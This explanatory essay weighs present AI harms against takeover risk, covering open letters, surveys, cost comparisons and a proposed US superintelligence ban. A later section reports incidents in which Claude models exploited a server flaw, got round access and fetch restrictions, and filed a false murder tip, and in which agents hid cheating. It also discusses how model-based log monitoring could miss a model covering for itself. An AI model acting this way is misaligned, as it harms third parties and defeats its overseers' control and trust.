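On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, more than 1,000 technology leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio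 and Stuart Russell. Frank and Klincewicz, in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, later put the number of signatories at about 34,000.

Besides takeover, the letter asked whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda and replace people in fulfilling jobs. It also called for audits, watermarks on AI-generated content and liability for harm. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

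Nine days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. The letter had cited their paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which discusses the biases and environmental impact of large language models. They agreed with the letter's call for watermarks but objected to its talk of powerful digital minds. In their view the harms come from what companies do now, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws that make companies document their training data and answer for what their products do.

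On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the statement, which required no particular action from them. Their signatures made critics more suspicious, because they were running the companies whose products they described as a possible cause of extinction.

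### The complaint of distraction

Crawford and Calo (2016) had made a similar complaint in *Nature*, arguing that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They said hospitals, courts and employers were adopting AI that nobody had properly studied. In Chicago, for example, software listed people likely to be involved in a shooting. The list made the police more likely to target some of them but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to pay for studies of how such systems affect everyone involved.

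Their demand was reasonable, but they had little evidence that worry about takeover explained the lack of studies. Researchers may have neglected court software because vendors kept it secret, or because few people had both the legal and technical training to study it.

In the same issue, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies argued for more work on the risk of takeover. He wrote that the first superintelligent AI might be the only one people ever build, because it could improve itself and start changing the world according to its own values. He wanted a well-funded project to give it good values.

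*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction claim into causal steps and questions each of them. On one version of the claim, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk brought in money, that money might not have come at the expense of work on discrimination. The paper concedes that executives could create a distraction by using extinction risk to argue for self-regulation.

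Critics can make the same complaint about AI ethics. Frank and Klincewicz point out that work on AI ethics takes time away from global poverty and climate change, which they consider arguably more important. A campaigner who accuses takeover researchers of using up scarce money therefore needs to show that the money would otherwise have helped people whom AI is harming, since some of it might have gone to malaria nets instead.

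### The argument for ethics first

The best argument for giving present harms priority has five steps:

1. AI systems already injure people, so nobody has to guess whether the harm will happen.
2. Investigators can name many of the victims, who can then claim compensation.
3. Developers and regulators know measures that reduce the harm, such as comparing error rates between groups and giving reasons for refusals.
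4. Predictions of takeover are speculative, and they flatter developers by making their products seem immensely powerful and their own experts indispensable.
5. Money and legislative time should therefore go to present harms first.

The third step is weaker than it looks. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that software used by American judges was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future offenders as it was white defendants. Its seller replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 70 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It will still wrongly flag 30 percent of the people in the first group who will not reoffend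 (15 of 50), but only 7.5 percent in the second (6 of 80). Testing cannot settle which kind of equality matters more.

But a court can at least stop using the tool while people argue about it, and many other harms have simpler remedies. For example, a rejected tenant can get a letter next month explaining the reasons.

The claim about flattery is partly right. A warning that a product could end civilisation does make it sound impressive, and Musk did start a rival laboratory soon after calling for a pause. But the warnings have also worked against developers, because advocacy groups now quote them in lawsuits and senators quote them in support of bans. Whether a warning benefits the person who gives it also doesn't affect whether it is true.

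### The argument for takeover first

The opposing argument starts from what makes a takeover different:

1. If humans cannot regain control, the loss is permanent.
2. Most other harms leave people able to repeal a bad law, compensate victims or withdraw a product.
3. After a takeover they could do none of these things, so they would also lose the chance to end discrimination or share the gains from automation.
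4. Precautions have to work the first time.
5. Even a fairly small chance of takeover therefore justifies acting on it before anything else.

This argument is strongest as a claim about timing. Research on safeguards may have to start early, but that doesn't mean work on takeover should get most of the money.

The second step also understates how hard present harms are to repair. A government can pay a man for two years of wrongful imprisonment but can't give him back the time. Surveillance can also help a government stay in power indefinitely, which would make a present harm nearly as hard to reverse as a takeover.

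The last step depends on the size of the risk, about which informed people disagree widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists typically put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Superforecasters, who had good records of predicting other events, put it nearer 0.4 percent. Most people would refuse to board a plane with either chance of crashing, but neither figure shows how much a particular law would reduce the risk.

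### Accumulating harms and normal technology

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the two camps are partly describing the same danger. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she separates a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, lost jobs and violations of rights gradually weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have survived makes it collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) also argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse. One expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) considered it a misconception that catastrophe comes from rogue AI rather than "slow structural harms to society".

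Kasirzadeh's argument gives someone who cares only about catastrophe a reason to care about surveillance and propaganda. But it could become an excuse to call every harm existential. A tool that rejects qualified tenants is unjust even if it doesn't threaten civilisation, and a regulator gains nothing by claiming that it does. The slow collapse Kasirzadeh describes also differs from takeover, since people might remain in control of their AI systems throughout.

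Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that takeover deserves special treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people slowly reorganised their work around them. They expect AI to take as long, which would give society time to adapt, and they think ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access will keep humans in control. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone else less able to cope when something failed.

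Their point about delay is strongest for hospitals and courts, where old computers and cautious lawyers slow adoption, and much weaker for AI laboratories, which can use a new model the day they finish it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, society could have much less time to adapt than it had with electricity.

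### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, focused on its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks.

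Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

These are good experiments, with large samples and preregistered hypotheses, and they make it hard to argue that readers can hold only one worry about AI at a time. But a survey respondent can give both bias and extinction the highest score, whereas a parliament with limited time has less left for hiring tools if it devotes more to superintelligence. Reading a few headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, agenda-setting and regulators as open questions.

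Researchers could test these claims more directly by asking officials to divide a fixed budget after reading different briefings, or by tracking whether committees held fewer hearings on discrimination after holding hearings on extinction.

The 2026 polls mentioned earlier don't settle the order either. Most people expected AI to reduce job opportunities and most worried about serious harm from it, but these results come from separate surveys, so they can't show which concern people would put first. "Serious harm" could also mean either a takeover or a chatbot that encourages suicide. A good poll would make people choose between the concerns and ask how likely and how bad they thought each outcome was. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts separate questions about the likelihood and impact of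 18 scenarios.

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025, showing each expert the others' reasons between rounds. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts thought AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to copy itself, had a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical safeguards, five risks, not including discrimination, remained above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

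The experts' answers appear to put takeover and jobs ahead of most present harms, and the order of the answers is probably more reliable than the percentages. The study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1 percent of annual American output, so a mild recession would qualify. Dangerous capabilities also include help for human criminals, so 21.5 percent is not an estimate of takeover. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 71 percent likely, but the risks overlap, which lowers that figure.

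### Two programmes compared

Suppose a government has $100 million for one of two programmes. It could hire inspectors to check AI in hospitals. Crawford and Calo describe the kind of error the inspectors might find. A model recommended sending home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because the hospital had always put such patients straight into intensive care, so the training data did not show how much danger they were in. Assume that the inspectors would save 500 lives.

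Alternatively, the government could fund research on controlling frontier models. Assume that this lowers the chance of a takeover that kills all 8 billion people from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. On average it saves

0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 lives

which is 160 times as many as the inspectors save. The research would come out ahead even if it lowered the chance by only 1 in 15 million. But several changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

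| Changed assumption | Lives saved by inspection | Expected lives saved by research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 80,000 |
| The catastrophe kills 1 million people | 500 | 10 |
| The research lowers the chance by 1 in 100 million | 500 | 80 |
| The research has a 49.8 percent chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it | 500 | 320 |
| The inspections also lower the chance of takeover by 1 in 100,000 | 80,500 | 80,000 |

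The table's fourth row is relevant to the complaint that talk of takeover encourages developers to race. With these figures, the government should prefer inspection only if the research is almost as likely to backfire as to help. A critic would therefore need to show that the research usually backfires, or that it does much more damage when it backfires than good when it helps. The last row represents Kasirzadeh's view that work on present harms also makes a catastrophe less likely.

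The main weakness of the calculation is that nobody can measure a change of 1 in 100,000 in the chance of takeover. If the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the government would probably never find out, whereas it can count deaths in inspected hospitals and compare them with deaths elsewhere. Multiplying a guess by 8 billion will nearly always favour the takeover research, so officials should insist on some evidence that the research works, such as a method that reliably catches models deceiving their operators in tests.

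Some people would choose the inspectors whatever the table showed. They would argue that if the government runs the hospitals, its own software is killing patients, so it owes them safe treatment before it reduces dangers that others create. This is a good argument, but it also implies that AI developers owe the public the research on takeover, because they are creating that danger. The government could then spend its $100 million on inspectors and make the developers pay for the research.

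### What Claude did on real websites

Better evidence from AI systems' behaviour would improve the guesses about takeover. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, an Anthropic report of 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

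In the best-known case, on 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form about an unsolved murder. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News.

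The report is good evidence that Claude sometimes works around restrictions that should have stopped it, and that its developer may take months to notice and tell the people affected, but it is weak evidence that a takeover is approaching. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The Philadelphia model followed a badly designed task too literally, and nothing in the case suggests that it wanted power or resisted being turned off. Anthropic also remained in control and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

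How far such incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how often they would happen if takeover were not a real danger. For example, someone might think there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, and expect reports like this with 90 percent probability if it is and 60 percent if models are merely careless. The report should raise their estimate only to about 7 percent.

Some other incidents are more worrying, and Anthropic called the October cases significantly less severe than those it had reported in July and September. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with a live internet connection. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had turned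 off Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models, so the public would presumably see such behaviour less often. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating, but they were trying to get the answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The evidence of a takeover risk would be stronger if a model pursued the same unauthorised goal across unrelated tasks, copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach, or kept working after an order to stop.

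*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for such behaviour in about 481 million records of work by Anthropic's models. A first scan flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. It found four serious incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. Using Claude is a sensible way to find careless mistakes in so many records, but it is much less reassuring about deliberate deception, because a model that deceives its developer might also cover up for a copy of itself. An outside auditor could have people or another company's model recheck a random sample.

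### Duties that serve both concerns

People who disagree about takeover can still agree on such an audit. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose this kind of cooperation in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), using the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023), recommend separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics around it. They warn that continued fighting could leave both kinds of risk unmanaged.

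Incident reports are the most promising example. The false murder tip would have fallen outside California's narrow definition of a reportable incident. A better rule could cover any unauthorised action by an AI system on somebody else's computer, and any serious decision about a person that an authority later overturned because of an AI error. The same office could receive both kinds of report within, say, ten days, and would learn about both models that evade restrictions and benefit systems that wrongly cut people off.

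Audits for present harms and audits for takeover risk overlap less. Both require access to a company's systems and staff, so one law could grant it to both kinds of auditor. But checking a hiring tool for bias requires data on applicants' race and sex, while checking whether a model evades its operators requires secure computers and people skilled at hacking, so an auditor who can do one may not be able to do the other.

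The ability to shut down a system also protects against both present harms and takeover, as long as it works. A hospital that switches off a faulty system for ranking patients needs nurses who can still do the ranking themselves. The developer of a frontier model must be able to shut down every running copy, including those on customers' computers, and should rehearse doing so. If a shutdown button works on obedient software, that is little evidence that it would stop a model that gets around restrictions.

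Other duties do conflict. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers look for bias without the developer's permission, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Monitoring every conversation may catch someone misusing a model, but it considerably reduces users' privacy. Limiting frontier development to three licensed companies would make inspection easier but give those companies the concentrated power that Gebru and her colleagues objected to. In these cases lawmakers have to decide which danger is greater, and they cannot avoid the choice by agreeing on wording.

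### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made that choice in a bill they introduced in September 2026, which has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would halt development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place.

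After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This resembles China's ethics review, except that a government department would decide instead of a committee inside the company.

The penalties are the harshest of any measure discussed so far. A person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves it. A dissolved company loses everything it owns, so by the deterrence inequality even a modest chance of detection should deter most companies. But companies will know that prosecutors and judges may hesitate to destroy a business with thousands of employees over a doubtful case.

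Many cases would be doubtful. According to Reason, the bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and another is deceiving humans. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. By their own account, the bill would therefore outlaw existing models, although Casar said it would not pause all AI. Reason adds that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

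A defender could answer that existing models are the problem. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors cite recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. But if Congress wants to ban today's frontier models, it should do so openly and define them by tests that a developer can run beforehand. An engineer facing prison needs to know how much a model must speed up research to count as "greatly" accelerating it.

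Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. A shorter bill would take less legislative time, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement clearly. Reason found that the current bill mentions the term once and never defines it.

The sponsors' summary contains no duties on discrimination, surveillance or layoffs. A pause would probably slow some job losses, and it might delay medical discoveries. It would do little for people harmed by simpler systems, because a landlord or benefits office could keep using a biased scoring tool that has none of the banned traits. An earlier bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez addresses both sets of concerns. It would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law protecting workers, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity.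 Campaigners on both sides therefore have a reason to support it, but either side could keep construction stopped for years by insisting that its part of the law was too weak.
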